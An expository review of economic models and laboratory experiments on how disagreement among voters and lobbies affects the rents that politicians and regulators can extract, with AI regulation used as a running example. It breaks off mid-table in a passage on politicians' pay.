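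The voters here disagree over who gets the money. If they differed only in how much they liked the incumbent's foreign policy, they would not have to underbid each other for favours. Ferejohn's remedy is for everyone to vote on overall performance. If all three districts remove the incumbent whenever total spending falls below 72, he gains nothing by playing them off against each other. This is hard to sustain, because a district that gets a new bridge will be tempted to forgive him for neglecting the other two. A rule that forced him to divide the money equally would have a similar effect to voting on overall performance.

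Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a mistake in Ferejohn's solution. He had voters set the same performance target every term, but they can do better by starting with a demanding target and relaxing it over time, which gets more effort out of the politician early on. The correction concerns the best strategy for a single voter and doesn't obviously affect the problem of divided voters.

A ruler may be able to divide groups even when they want the same thing. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) models two groups of producers who would both be better off under democracy and can remove the ruler if they act together. But one group has to propose removing the ruler, and the ruler can make the other group a counteroffer before it replies.

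Suppose a ruler takes 6 a year from each of two groups and leaves each with 4, while under democracy each would have 10. If group A proposed removing him, he would offer group B a year without taxes, plus the 6 he takes from A. B would then have 16 this year and 4 in every later year. If B values each year half as much as the one before, those later years are worth 4 in total, and the offer is worth 20. Democracy is also worth 20 to B, so B would gain nothing by joining a revolt. A foresees this and never proposes one, so the ruler keeps taking 6 a year from each group without having to pay the bribe.

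More patient groups are harder to buy off. If B valued each year at 80 per cent of the one before, democracy would be worth 50, and the ruler could take only 1.5 a year from each group in normal times. Foreign aid that goes only to the ruler makes groups easier to buy off, since he can add it to the bribe.

This strategy is possible because the ruler can tax and reward each group separately and can respond to a challenge before the groups have agreed. A law that required him to treat both groups alike would stop him from taxing and rewarding them separately. The strategy would also fail if he needed the support of every group to stay in office, or had to compete against serious rivals. A regulator who can grant waivers to one company at a time can use such tactics more easily than one who must apply the same rule to all.

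Inequality works differently here than in Polo's model. A more productive group has more to gain from democracy and costs more to buy off, so greater inequality between the groups restrains the ruler. (The paper's abstract gives the opposite effect, but the formal result and its explanation agree.) Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this may be why powerful producers such as Botswana's cattle owners kept their governments in check. They admit that a small change in the order of moves could reverse the result. If the ruler could wait until both groups had agreed and then bribe one of them, he would pick the poorer one, and inequality might help him.

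Padro i Miquel's ruler, unlike theirs, has a loyal following. He belongs to one of two ethnic groups and needs its support, yet he takes money from its members, and they still defend him because they expect worse from a leader of the other group. They put up with him as long as

loss ≤ δ(*p* − *q*)(*V* − *W*)

The loss is what the leader takes from a supporter in taxes this period, minus the value of any patronage he gives back. *V* is the value of the future to the supporter if the supporter's group is in power next period, *W* is its value if the other group is, and δ is the weight on the future. The supporter's group stays in power with probability *p* if it keeps its leader and *q* if it removes him.

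If *V* − *W* is 100, δ is 0.9, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, the leader can take up to 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36 from each supporter. If the group could replace him without risking its hold on power, *q* would equal *p* and he could take nothing. Supporters will also accept more theft from their own leader when the rival group's leaders become able to steal more, because *W* falls.

This mechanism needs a deeper division than Ferejohn's. Each group must expect to do much worse under the other's leader, and removing its own leader must put the group's power at risk. Padro i Miquel had post-colonial Africa in mind but thinks well-functioning democracies differ only in degree. His example is a voter with conservative moral views who tolerates some misbehaviour by a candidate because withholding the vote would make a liberal victory slightly more likely. Similarly, people who want strict AI rules, and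 care enough about AI for it to affect their vote, might forgive a senator's dealings with a donor if the opponent had promised to repeal those rules.

A competitive primary would weaken the mechanism, because party members could replace a dishonest candidate without handing the seat to the other side. Cooperation between the groups can also eliminate theft, if each removes its own leader whenever he steals from anyone and both are patient enough. But each group has to trust the other to do its part, and a leader who benefits from their distrust has a strong incentive to maintain it.

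Some evidence comes from rural India, where the law reserves political office in some villages for members of particular groups. In principle, a reserved office lets voters reject a bad leader from their own group without fear that the other group will take over. In *Reservations and the Politics of Fear*, Anderson and Francois find that reservations improve governance, but only when the group that receives them is neither extremely powerful nor extremely weak.

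### From politicians to agencies

Voters don't elect the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and Congress sets the agency's budget. If voters let politicians get away with a certain amount of self-dealing, politicians can do some of it through the agency. A president could appoint someone who will drop a case against a donor, and a legislator could make next year's budget depend on how the agency treats a company in his state.

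Extracting rent through regulation may lose a politician fewer votes than a tax would. In Polo's model, voters see the whole rent and judge the candidates on it, whereas Stigler describes voters who pay little attention to regulation. In Polo's formula, the median voter would barely respond to rent taken this way, so the politician could take more.

Appointments can also be a reward in themselves. Golden argues in *Political Patronage, Bureaucracy, & Corruption in Postwar Italy* that postwar Italian politicians regularly evaded civil service rules and filled the bureaucracy with partisan appointees instead of experts because this patronage helped incumbents win elections.

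Whoever can dismiss an official can control what the official does afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues recount how Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, kept a signed but undated resignation letter from every government employee. Some officials arrived at work to find that he had filled in the date. In Mobutu's Zaire, Nguza Karl-i-Bond was foreign minister before he was sentenced to death for treason in 1977. He became prime minister two years later, was in exile by 1981 and was ambassador to the United States by 1985. Officials with careers like these had little chance to build power of their own.

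Job security therefore affects how politicians and regulators divide a rent. A regulator whom the president can dismiss at any time can't keep much of it, since the president can find a replacement who will pass more on. A regulator with a fixed term and a secure budget is better protected from such demands, but can also keep more of what the lobbies offer. Independence from politicians removes one way of extracting a rent, but lobbies can still bid against each other for the regulator's decisions.

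The Italian case may be a poor guide to the United States. According to Golden, bad government in Italy went together with widespread political corruption, but bureaucratic inefficiency in the United States did not.

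## Models in which disagreement does not raise rents

In the bidding model, a regulator earns most when lobbies want opposite things. That result assumes that lobbies pay only for the policy they get, that the regulator can refuse every offer, and that everyone knows the relevant facts. In some models that drop one or more of these assumptions, disagreement brings the regulator less money. In others, the regulator's gain has little to do with disagreement.

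### Contests in which the losers also pay

A company that spends $10 million on lobbyists and advertisements doesn't get the money back if Congress votes the other way. In an all-pay contest, no side gets its spending back, and the side that spends most wins the whole prize. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) studies lobbying contests in which the prize is worth more to some contenders than to others.

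Suppose that winning is worth *v*₁ to the stronger side and *v*₂ to the weaker side, and that both sides know both numbers. Neither can afford to be predictable. If the stronger side knew that its rival would spend 6, it would spend slightly more than 6, and the rival would have wasted its money. Each side therefore varies its spending at random. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, set out the amounts. The stronger side is equally likely to spend anything between 0 and *v*₂, so it spends *v*₂/2 on average. The weaker side spends nothing with probability 1 − *v*₂/*v*₁ and otherwise behaves like the stronger side. Expected total spending is

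(*v*₂/2)(1 + *v*₂/*v*₁)

If the prize is worth 10 to each side, they spend 10 between them, the full value of the prize. If it is worth 20 to one side and 10 to the other, the weaker side stays out half the time. The stronger side then spends 5 on average and the weaker side 2.5, for a total of 7.5. The weaker side wins a quarter of the time and breaks even. Hillman and Riley used this effect to explain why many political contests attract few groups, and why those groups spend so little compared with what they could win.

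Galiani and colleagues contrast this result with the models they tested, because here differences between the contenders reduce rents. These are differences in how much each side has at stake, not in how far apart their policy goals are. A side's stake is how much better off it is if it gets its way than if its rival wins. When a strict lobby and a lenient lobby move further apart, both stakes grow, because each side loses more if the other wins. If both stakes rise from 10 to 20, total spending doubles to 20. Spending also doubles when the stakes are unequal, rising from 7.5 to 15 as stakes of 20 and 10 become 40 and 20.

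In both models, sides with more at stake spend more, and the models differ mainly when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a regulator with no preference of its own must give the whole prize to one of two lobbies. If each lobby has a stake of 10, they spend 10 in total in either model. If one stake rises to 20, the regulator still collects 10 in the bidding model, because that is what the stronger lobby pays to beat its rival. In the contest, total spending falls to 7.5 because the weaker lobby often gives up.

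Unequal stakes reduce spending in the basic model only if each side knows the other's stake. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard 2010) assumes instead that each side knows its own stake but only the range of its rival's. If the sides are equal and one becomes slightly stronger, both spend more. This holds however little private information there is, as long as any stake down to zero remains possible. For example, if both stakes are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, Kirkegaard's formulas give expected total spending of about 3.3. If one side's range becomes much wider, the total approaches 5. Real lobbies rarely know exactly what a rule is worth to their opponents, so the claim that unequal stakes reduce spending needs more support than the basic model provides.

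If the basic model is right, a regulator who keeps the money wants evenly matched contenders. With three contenders whose stakes are 20, 10 and 10, the regulator can expect at most 7.5. If it excluded the strongest, it could expect 10 from the other two. A limit on spending can also make the contest more even. With stakes of 20 and 10 and a limit of 4.9, both sides spend up to the limit and each wins half the time, so the total rises from 7.5 to 9.8. *Comparing all pay auctions under complete information* attributes the general result to Che and Gale.

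These totals are the most that the regulator could gain. Baye and colleagues give an example in which several companies want a monopoly over a public utility and a consumer group opposes them. If winning is worth 2 to the consumers and 1 to each of two companies, total spending is 0.75 when only one company lobbies and about 0.72 when both do. A regulator who received all of it as bribes would prefer that only one company lobby. But if the lobbyists spend all of it on work that benefits nobody, the expected loss to society equals the whole monopoly profit. *The social cost of contestable benefits* argues that such losses are smaller in high-income democracies because the groups that lobby there usually want something their members will share, so members can free-ride on each other.

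In the contest, one side wins the policy outright, whereas in the bidding model evenly matched lobbies can pay for a compromise. Researchers could also look at what the losers spent, because a truthful bidder that loses outright pays nothing, while a loser in an all-pay contest has already spent its money.

### Pressure groups that limit waste

Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) focuses more on the policies that lobbying produces than on what officials collect. An important part of his theory is deadweight cost, the value that a tax or subsidy destroys when it changes people's behaviour.

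Suppose a subsidy of $100 costs taxpayers $120, because the tax discourages some of them from working or investing, and is worth $90 to its recipients. The deadweight cost is $30. If the policy became more wasteful, the same $100 might cost taxpayers $150 and be worth only $70 to recipients. Recipients would then have less reason to lobby for it, and taxpayers more reason to lobby against it. Disagreement therefore limits waste, as long as taxpayers can organise. Becker argued that the same competition can lead governments to correct market failures, since the supporters of a policy that creates more value than it destroys gain more than its opponents lose.

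The theory does not specify how much an official gains from this competition. Taxpayers might spend their money on advertisements and demonstrations, which change the policy without benefiting the official. In the bidding model, they would also have to pay the official to resist the other side. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to know whether officials gain when a policy becomes more wasteful and its opponents fight harder.

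The evidence for Becker's theory is mixed. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando tested it on American decisions about which species to list as endangered. Interest groups responded to the costs and benefits of a listing, as Becker would expect. But the results didn't support the idea that pressure from one group changes how much pressure its opponents apply.

Officials may also have their own reasons to prefer wasteful policies. In Drazen and Limão's *Government Gains from Self-Restraint* (2004), a government that bargains with lobbies does better by limiting the cash it can give them, because the limit strengthens its bargaining position. This holds even though cash is the efficient way to help the lobbies. Dixit and colleagues had earlier suggested that it was the lobbies who might want such a limit.

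### Rivals as a source of information

A regulator may learn more from lobbies that disagree. Suppose a developer has tested a new model and can show the results to a regulator or withhold them, but can't forge them. A regulator that knows the tests took place can assume that withheld results are bad. Developers with good results will publish them, and those with middling results will follow to avoid looking as bad as the worst. But if the regulator doesn't know which tests the developer ran, it can't tell whether any results were withheld.

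A developer will report whatever suggests that its model is safe, and an opponent with access to the same results will report whatever suggests that it is dangerous. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) shows that this kind of competition can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the decision that full information would support. Disagreement then gives the regulator knowledge instead of money, and moves policy towards what the regulator would have chosen with all the facts.

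Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why it can help to have a separate investigator for each side. Suppose an agency can't observe how hard an investigator works, so it bases his pay on the resulting decision. A neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision where it was, as if he had found nothing. The agency can't reward him for the extra work without also rewarding idleness. Two advocates are easier to motivate, because the agency can reward each for finding evidence that moves the decision in one direction.

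Opposed groups can also watch the regulator. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews theories in which interest groups raise the alarm when an agency departs from what Congress wanted. An agency that demanded favours from one side would then risk a complaint from the other. Disagreement would make rent extraction harder, at least if Congress disapproved of such demands.

But information doesn't always replace payment. Officials have limited time, and Groll and O'Halloran cite models in which lobbies make contributions to get a hearing. An official could earn a rent by selling access even if every meeting then improved the decision. In other models they review, an agency may have to share some of an industry's preferences before the industry will reveal what it knows. Policy would then move towards what the industry wants even though nobody had paid for the change.

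This benefit of disagreement also requires both sides to have evidence. If only the developer can run the tests, the opponent has nothing to reveal. And if both sides want to hide the same fact, neither will reveal it, even if they disagree about other matters.

The information models therefore predict that new evidence from a lobby will change decisions, even if the lobby offers the official nothing else. In the basic bidding model, only a better offer would change them.

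### Paying an agency to stay silent

An agency may hold evidence that Congress lacks. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a company, the agency that regulates it, and Congress, which oversees the agency. The company has either high or low costs and knows which. The agency sometimes finds proof of the company's costs. It can show this proof to Congress or hide it, but can't forge it.

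Congress has to allow a high-cost company more money. A low-cost company that passes for a high-cost one keeps the difference, so it has a reason to pay the agency to hide the proof. The most that the agency can receive is

stake / (1 + *λ*)

The stake is what the company gains from the agency's silence. Giving the agency a benefit worth one dollar costs the company 1 + *λ* dollars, because bribery carries legal risks and an official may value entertainment at less than the company spends on it. If the stake is $30 million and *λ* is 0.5, the agency can receive up to $20 million. The value of *λ* may be much higher for a scattered group of consumers, who would have to organise before they could offer anything.

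Congress could reward the agency for evidence, but if the agency can get $20 million for staying silent, it will want at least that much to report what it knows. Congress can also reduce what is at stake by reimbursing most of the company's costs, whatever they are. A low-cost company then gains little by pretending to have high costs, but it also has little reason to become more efficient. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the possibility of capture leads to weak incentives of this kind, so policy can change to prevent bribery even if nobody ever pays a bribe.

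In this model, the agency can gain from a single company, whereas in the basic bidding model a regulator facing one lobby earns no net rent. The agency's power comes from the secret, so lobbies don't need to disagree.

Disagreement can still make policy worse. The published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), finds that a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, which in the model means regulation that leaves Congress less informed about the industry. For example, a developer might pay an agency to hide evidence that its system is dangerous, while a rival might pay to hide evidence that it is safe. Congress could then lose both kinds of evidence, even though the two companies have opposing interests. Laffont and Tirole warn that the inefficiencies caused by several groups "may compound rather than cancel", which directly challenges the more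 hopeful reading of Becker.

Having an independent auditor publish the evidence would help to test this explanation. The agency could then no longer sell its silence, so its gains should fall. In the bidding model, however, lobbies pay for a decision that everyone can see, so publication alone would make little difference to what they pay.

### When the threat of lobbying is enough

A lobby can influence an agency by making its work harder. Laffont and Tirole mention that an industry can reward an agency by not criticising it in public. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, an industry can instead respond to a proposed rule with hostile testimony, a public campaign or a lawsuit.

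The model measures a rule by its strictness. The industry wants 0 and the agency wants *x*ₐ. The agency proposes a rule, and the industry then decides how much effort to put into weakening it. An effort of *e* costs the industry *αe*², lowers the rule by *e* and imposes a burden of *βe* on the agency. If Congress has given the agency enough discretion, the final rule is

*x*ₐ − *β*/(2*α*)

The threat is strongest when lobbying is cheap for the industry and troublesome for the agency. Once *β* reaches 2*αx*ₐ, the agency gives the industry what it wants and the industry doesn't need to lobby at all. Groll and O'Halloran suggest this as a definition of capture. For an agency that wants a rule of 10, with *α* = 1 and no outside shocks, the model gives these results:

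| Burden on the agency (*β*) | Proposed rule | Lobbying effort | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agency that doesn't mind being lobbied proposes 20, because it expects the industry to bring the rule down to 10. As lobbying becomes more of a burden to the agency, the agency starts with a weaker proposal and the industry does less to oppose it. The industry lobbies least in the last row, where it gets everything it wants, so the amount of lobbying is a misleading measure of its influence.

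Nobody pays the agency, so its net rent is zero at best and negative once the threat changes the rule. It can't avoid this loss by refusing an offer, as a regulator in the bidding model could. This in effect reverses McChesney's theory, since the lobby threatens the official. Any contributions go to Congress, which sets the default rule and limits the agency's discretion. If Congress cares only about money, the contributions can be small because no rival lobby bids against the industry.

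A Congress that cares only about policy would choose an agency stricter than itself to offset the pressure. With a burden of 8, a Congress that wanted a rule of 10 would prefer an agency that wanted 14. Congress may therefore appoint a strict regulator without wanting equally strict rules.

Groll and O'Halloran's model has only one lobby, so it can't show what disagreement would do. A safety group that could also sue the agency might make the rule stricter again, but the agency would then face trouble from both sides and still receive nothing. A change in the agency's resources would better test this model against the bidding model. If Congress gave the agency more lawyers, lobbying would burden it less, and Groll and O'Halloran's model predicts both stricter rules and more lobbying. The bidding model predicts no such effect unless the extra lawyers changed which policy the regulator preferred.

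### How the predictions compare

Low spending on lobbying fits several of these models. One side may be too weak to compete, the lobbies may agree with each other, or the agency may have given way before anyone had to spend much. The table therefore lists evidence other than spending.

| Model | What the regulator gains | What happens to policy | What would distinguish it from the bidding model |
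|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding by opposed lobbies | A net rent that grows with the distance between their goals | Stays near the regulator's choice if the lobbies are evenly matched | (Baseline) |
| All-pay contest (Hillman and Riley) | At most the total spent, which falls when one side's stake pulls ahead if both stakes are known | One side gets everything | Losers spend heavily and get nothing |
| Competing pressure groups (Becker) | No clear prediction | Opposition limits waste | Stronger opposition changes policy without benefiting officials |
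| Rival sources of information (Milgrom and Roberts; Dewatripont and Tirole) | Better information | Moves towards the fully informed choice | New evidence changes decisions without a better offer |
| Hidden evidence (Laffont and Tirole) | Payment for silence or a reward for disclosure | Weaker incentives for the regulated company | Publishing the evidence reduces the agency's gains |
| Threat of lobbying (Groll and O'Halloran) | Nothing, and often a loss | Moves towards the industry | A better-resourced agency writes stricter rules and attracts more lobbying |

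## Laboratory experiments with lobbies and elections

In a laboratory, researchers can change how much people disagree while keeping everything else the same. This lets them test whether disagreement enriches officials, a question that comparisons between countries can't settle. Galiani and colleagues ran two such experiments at Xiamen University in China in 2015, one on lobbying and one on elections.

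The subjects were students from any field. They answered a five-question quiz on the rules and then played 20 rounds over a computer network, the last 16 for money, at about $0.10 per point. The computer reshuffled groups and roles every round, so a subject who paid an official in one round might be the official in the next.

### Two lobbies and a tax rate

The lobbying experiment had 90 subjects in five sessions. They played in groups of three, with two principals (called "petitioners" in the instructions) and one agent (the "implementer"). The agent chose a tax rate of 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and the tax paid for a public good that all three players valued equally. Before the agent chose, each principal promised a payment between 0 and 1 point for each rate, without seeing the other's offers.

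The agent had an income of 2. The principals had 4 between them, divided into 2 and 2, 1 and 3, or 0 and 4. At a tax rate of τ, a player with income *y* received

(1 − τ)*y* + 2√(2τ)

and each principal received one extra point to make payments from. When all the incomes are equal, all three players like 50 per cent best, so nobody has a reason to pay. When they are unequal, the poorer principal wants a higher rate and the richer one a lower rate, while the agent still prefers 50 per cent. In the most unequal game, the rates were worth this much before any payments:

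| Tax rate | Agent | Poorer principal | Richer principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.91 | 2.41 | 5.41 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 75% | 2.95 | 3.45 | 4.45 |

In the truthful equilibrium of the bidding model, the agent chooses 50 per cent, the rate it would prefer without payments, and each principal pays the agent an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the other two players. Without the poorer principal, the agent would choose 25 per cent, and it and the richer principal would together gain about 0.33, so the poorer principal pays that amount. By the same reasoning, the richer principal pays 0.40. The agent should therefore collect 0.73 in total.

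Galiani and colleagues predicted 1.33. Their formula doesn't restrict the agent to three rates, or even to rates below 100 per cent. It assumes that the other two players would choose a tax of 200 per cent without the richer principal. The next table compares their predictions with those for the three rates that subjects could choose.

| Principals' incomes | Published prediction | Prediction with three rates | Average payment observed |
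|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 0 and 4 | 1.33 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

In the most unequal game, the observed payment is close to the corrected prediction. This is probably a coincidence, because agents collected 0.56 even when nobody disagreed. Only the remaining 0.22 can be due to inequality, and that is less than a third of the increase the model predicts.

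Even this increase is uncertain. The difference of 0.03 between the first two treatments is not statistically significant. The increases of 0.185 from the second treatment to the third and 0.22 from the first to the third are significant only at the 10 per cent level. The increase from the first to the third is not significant when the analysis controls for subjects' characteristics and differences between sessions.

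One reason is the small number of sessions. Subjects in the same session play against and learn from each other, so their decisions aren't independent. The analysis therefore treats each session as one unit, which leaves only five. With five units, an estimate has to be about 2.78 times its standard error to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the increase from the second treatment to the third is 2.77 times its standard error.

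The result looks stronger among the 57 per cent of subjects who answered every quiz question correctly. For them, the difference between the first and third treatments doubles to 0.44 and is significant at the 5 per cent level, although neither of the smaller steps is significant on its own. Galiani and colleagues suggest that some of the other subjects found the game too complicated. However, the restriction seems to apply only to the agent, because 56 per cent of the observations remain, and fewer than a fifth would have remained if all three players in a group had needed a perfect score. Agents who understand the game may choose better among the offers, but the principals who make those offers may not have had perfect scores.

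### Payments without a conflict

Principals paid 0.56 when everyone agreed, although the predicted payment was zero. Mistakes may explain part of this, since offers couldn't be negative and any mistake could only raise payments. The computer also chose at random for subjects who hadn't decided after 90 seconds, which would have raised payments too.

Some principals may have wanted to be fair. Because of their extra point, they started with 4 points each at the 50 per cent rate, while the agent had 3. A total payment of 0.67 to the agent would have made all three equal. The principals finished with 3.70 on average and the agent with 3.53, close to an equal split. Subjects also knew they might be the agent in the next round, although the reshuffling meant they couldn't expect a particular person to return a favour.

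Mistakes and fairness could have raised payments in the unequal games too. A researcher who had run only the most unequal game would have attributed the full 0.78 to the conflict between the principals. Studies of real lobbying have the same problem if they assume that a dispute caused every donation to a regulator's political allies, since some donors would have given anyway.

### Lobbies that pay for only one policy

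To make a truthful offer, a lobby must put a price on every policy the regulator might choose. A bill with ten optional provisions has 1,024 possible versions. Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), in *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, proposed a simpler "natural" equilibrium, in which each lobby offers money for at most one policy. They showed that a natural equilibrium always exists and takes much less computation to find than a truthful one.

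In an invented example, a strict lobby values a strict rule at 10, a moderate rule at 7 and a lenient rule at 0. A lenient lobby values the lenient rule at 10, the moderate rule at 7 and the strict rule at 0. The regulator doesn't care which rule it adopts. In the truthful equilibrium, each lobby offers 6 for its favourite rule and 3 for the moderate one. The regulator would collect 6 whichever rule it adopted, and it chooses the moderate rule, which is worth 14 to the lobbies together.

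In a natural equilibrium, each lobby offers 10 for its favourite rule and nothing for the others. The regulator chooses one of the extremes and collects 10. Neither lobby can do better by changing only its own offer. The loser would have to pay more than 10 to get its favourite rule, or 10 to get the moderate rule, which is worth only 7 to it. The regulator gains more than it would from truthful offers, and the lobbies keep nothing. The moderate rule is never adopted, although it is worth the most to the two lobbies combined.

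Kirchsteiger and Prat tested the natural and truthful equilibria with a game in which each predicts a different policy. Agents chose the policy predicted by the natural equilibrium in 65 per cent of matches and the one predicted by the truthful equilibrium in less than 5 per cent. About 30 per cent of matches fit neither. The result comes from a single game, but it is a serious problem for the truthful equilibrium, which many economists use to predict how lobbying affects policy. Kirchsteiger and Prat later published *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* (2001) on the subject.

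The experiment in Xiamen may contain similar evidence. Average tax rates were between 48 and 50 per cent in all three treatments, which Galiani and colleagues counted in favour of the model. But rates of 25 per cent in one group and 75 per cent in another also average 50. Agents had only three rates to choose from, so the reported standard deviations can be used to estimate how often they chose the highest or lowest. They did so in about 37 per cent of groups when incomes were equal, 73 per cent when incomes were 1 and 3, and 82 per cent when they were 0 and 4. Random choice would give 67 per cent.

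So the compromise that the truthful equilibrium predicts was rare when the principals disagreed most. We can't tell from the payments which kind of equilibrium the subjects were closer to. In the most unequal game, the agent collected 0.78, which is between the truthful prediction of 0.73 and the 0.93 the agent would have collected if each principal had paid only for its favourite rate.

If evenly matched opponents make natural offers, the regulator profits as it would from truthful offers, but the policy can move sharply to either side instead of staying where it was. An extreme rule would then be weak evidence that one side had captured the regulator, because the losing side might have offered almost as much.

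Galiani and colleagues limited the menu of tax rates partly to make agreement easier. They worried that if subjects could name any rate, one principal might offer money for 50 per cent and the other, after a small error, for 49 per cent. The agent could then collect only one payment. Lobbyists who write their own amendments face the same difficulty on a larger scale, which is another reason to doubt that they will jointly pay for a compromise.

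### Several principals and several agents

Policy often depends on more than one official. One legislator may control a hearing while another controls the agency's budget, and a company can offer something to both. In 2003, Andrea Prat and Aldo Rustichini published a theory of games in which each principal, such as a company, can pay each agent, such as a legislator, for particular actions. In the equilibria they studied, where nobody chooses at random, the agents' actions are efficient for the players taken together.

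*Games played through agents in the laboratory* (Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb, 2020) tested this theory with human principals and computerised agents. The theory predicted the agents' actions very well, but the principals' offers differed systematically from its predictions. This result is more favourable for efficiency than Kirchsteiger and Prat's, although the two studies used different games. Because the agents were computers, the experiment left out human officials' mistakes and sense of fairness.

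Ensthaler and colleagues could explain the offers with quantal response equilibrium, a theory in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, and expect others to make mistakes too. Ensthaler and colleagues also tested the explanation on data they hadn't used to fit it. A lobbying model may therefore predict an official's decision correctly but be wrong about how much the official received, which determines the rent.

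Officials can also know what a lobby has offered when the other lobbies don't. In *Competing mechanisms in games played through agents*, principals (here, the lobbies) can make their payments depend on messages from the agents (the officials). If one principal departs from the expected offers, the agents can report it, and the other principals' payments change to punish that principal. Agents could sometimes gain by agreeing on a false report, but in the experiment they told the truth most of the time. The estimated probability that they would collude on a lie rose from about 9 per cent at the start to just under 20 per cent by the end. Officials who work together for years have far more time to learn to collude than laboratory subjects do.

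### Spending that nobody gets back

In the games above, an agent receives the principals' money. Bullock and Rutström (2007), in *Policy making and rent-dissipation*, studied a contest in which players spend resources to move a transfer in their own favour. They combined Becker's theory of pressure groups with a Tullock-style contest. The size of the transfer depends on how much each side spends, so the prize isn't fixed.

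Total spending in such a contest can exceed the transfer, even if everyone is rational and indifferent to risk. Suppose two groups spend 6 each and their efforts almost cancel out, so only 3 changes hands. Together they have spent 12 on a transfer of 3, but either group would have lost much more if it alone had stopped spending. Bullock and Rutström found this kind of overspending whether or not the players had equal political power.

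The researchers also confirmed that weakening one player can reduce spending and increase the transfer, because the stronger side needs less effort to get more. If lobbying spending fell after a safety group or a start-up association lost influence, that would therefore be a bad sign for the group, even though less money was being wasted. The experiment can't show how much a regulator would gain, because the researchers treated the spending as a cost to society and nobody received it.

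### Two candidates and eight voters

The election experiment in Xiamen had 200 subjects in ten sessions. In each group of ten, two subjects were candidates and eight were voters. Each candidate proposed a tax rate and an amount of public good per voter, and the winner kept whatever tax revenue was left over. After the candidates made their proposals, the computer drew a number of extra points that every voter would receive if a particular candidate won. These points represented personal appeal, which candidates can't predict.

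Average income was always 6. In the equal treatments every voter had 6, while in the unequal ones six voters had 2 and two had 18. The experiment also varied how unpredictable the candidates' appeal was, with a standard deviation of either 0.5 or 1. In Polo's model, the rent is proportional to this standard deviation and to the ratio of mean to median income, which was 1 in the equal treatments and 3 in the unequal ones.

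Two of the published predictions are again impossible. A voter with an income of 2 pays only a third of a point in tax for each extra point of public good per person, and would like 9 points of it. But average income is only 6, so no tax could pay for this. If taxes can't exceed 100 per cent, the model predicts smaller rents in the unequal treatments:

| Voters' incomes | Uncertainty | Published prediction | Prediction with tax capped at 100% | Winner's average rent observed |
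|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 | Low | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.79 |
| All 6 | High | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.42 |
| Six with 2, two with 18 | Low | 15.0 | 10.8 | 9.40 |
| Six with 2, two with 18 | High | 30.1 | 19.1 | 8.67 |

Inequality raised rents by 2.6 points when uncertainty was low and by 2.3 points when it was high. The first difference is significant at the 5 per cent level and the second at the 1 per cent level, and both remain significant with controls. This is better evidence than that from the lobbying experiment, partly because this experiment had twice as many sessions.

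Galiani and colleagues expected increases of 10 and 20 points, and they attribute much of the shortfall to risk aversion. A risk-averse candidate accepts a smaller rent in return for a better chance of winning. They calculate that plausible degrees of risk aversion would reduce the first increase to between about 2 and 6 points and the second to between 4 and 12. The limit on taxes is a simpler explanation for part of the shortfall, since it reduces the expected increases to 5.8 and 9 points.

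Risk aversion also doesn't explain the first treatment well, where incomes are equal and uncertainty is low. It should reduce rents in every treatment, and the same degrees of risk aversion imply a rent of between 1 and 3 points in this one. Winners kept 6.79 points, more than the prediction for risk-neutral candidates. In the other three treatments, where the risk-neutral predictions were higher, candidates kept less than predicted. Random mistakes would produce a pattern like this, because they pull average behaviour towards the middle of the available range.

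When uncertainty doubled, average rents fell by 0.37 points in the equal treatments and by 0.73 in the unequal ones, but neither change is statistically significant. Galiani and colleagues show that risk aversion can't explain the lack of an increase either, because even risk-averse candidates should keep more rent when the election becomes harder to predict.

They think subjects may not have understood how uncertainty affected their chances. Only 56 per cent correctly answered the quiz question about whether a candidate's appeal could outweigh a rival's better proposal. Among candidates with perfect scores, greater uncertainty was associated with slightly higher rents in most comparisons, but the difference was never statistically significant. The design may have made the change easy to miss, since uncertainty alternated between low and high each round. The proposal screen reproduced in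 the appendix listed the voters' incomes but not how large the difference in appeal might be.

Both experiments create conflict by giving participants unequal incomes. This is a reasonable way to make them disagree about a tax, but in the election it also changes who pays for the rent. The two rich voters pay three-quarters of any tax, while the other six have the majority. If each voter paid an equal share of the rent, Polo's formula would predict no increase, however strongly voters disagreed about something other than taxes.

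Voters may disagree about AI because they have different beliefs about its dangers or value innovation differently. These experiments provide little information about whether such disagreements would let a politician keep more rent.

### Politicians' pay and unpredictable elections

In *Can paying politicians well reduce corruption?*, Heggedal, Helland and Morton (2022) used a simpler election. Each of two candidates chose only how much rent to take, and the winner received that rent and a salary. Computerised voters chose the candidate who offered them more, taking into account a random difference in the candidates' popularity. The instructions used neutral language and didn't mention politics, voters or rents.

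If the popularity difference is equally likely to be anything between −*Z* and *Z*, and the salary is *W*, each candidate should take

*r* = *Z* − *W*

or nothing if this is negative. Suppose *Z* is 50 and the salary is 1. Each candidate takes 49 and has an even chance of winning 50 in total, so the expected gain is 25. A candidate who took 10 more would win only 40 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of 60 is 24. Taking 10 less would raise the chance of winning to 60 per cent, but 60 per cent of 40 is also 24. A higher salary makes winning more valuable, so candidates take less rent to improve their chances.

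The experiment had five treatments with 48 subjects in each:

| Range of popularity (*Z*) | Salary (*W*) | Predicted rent |
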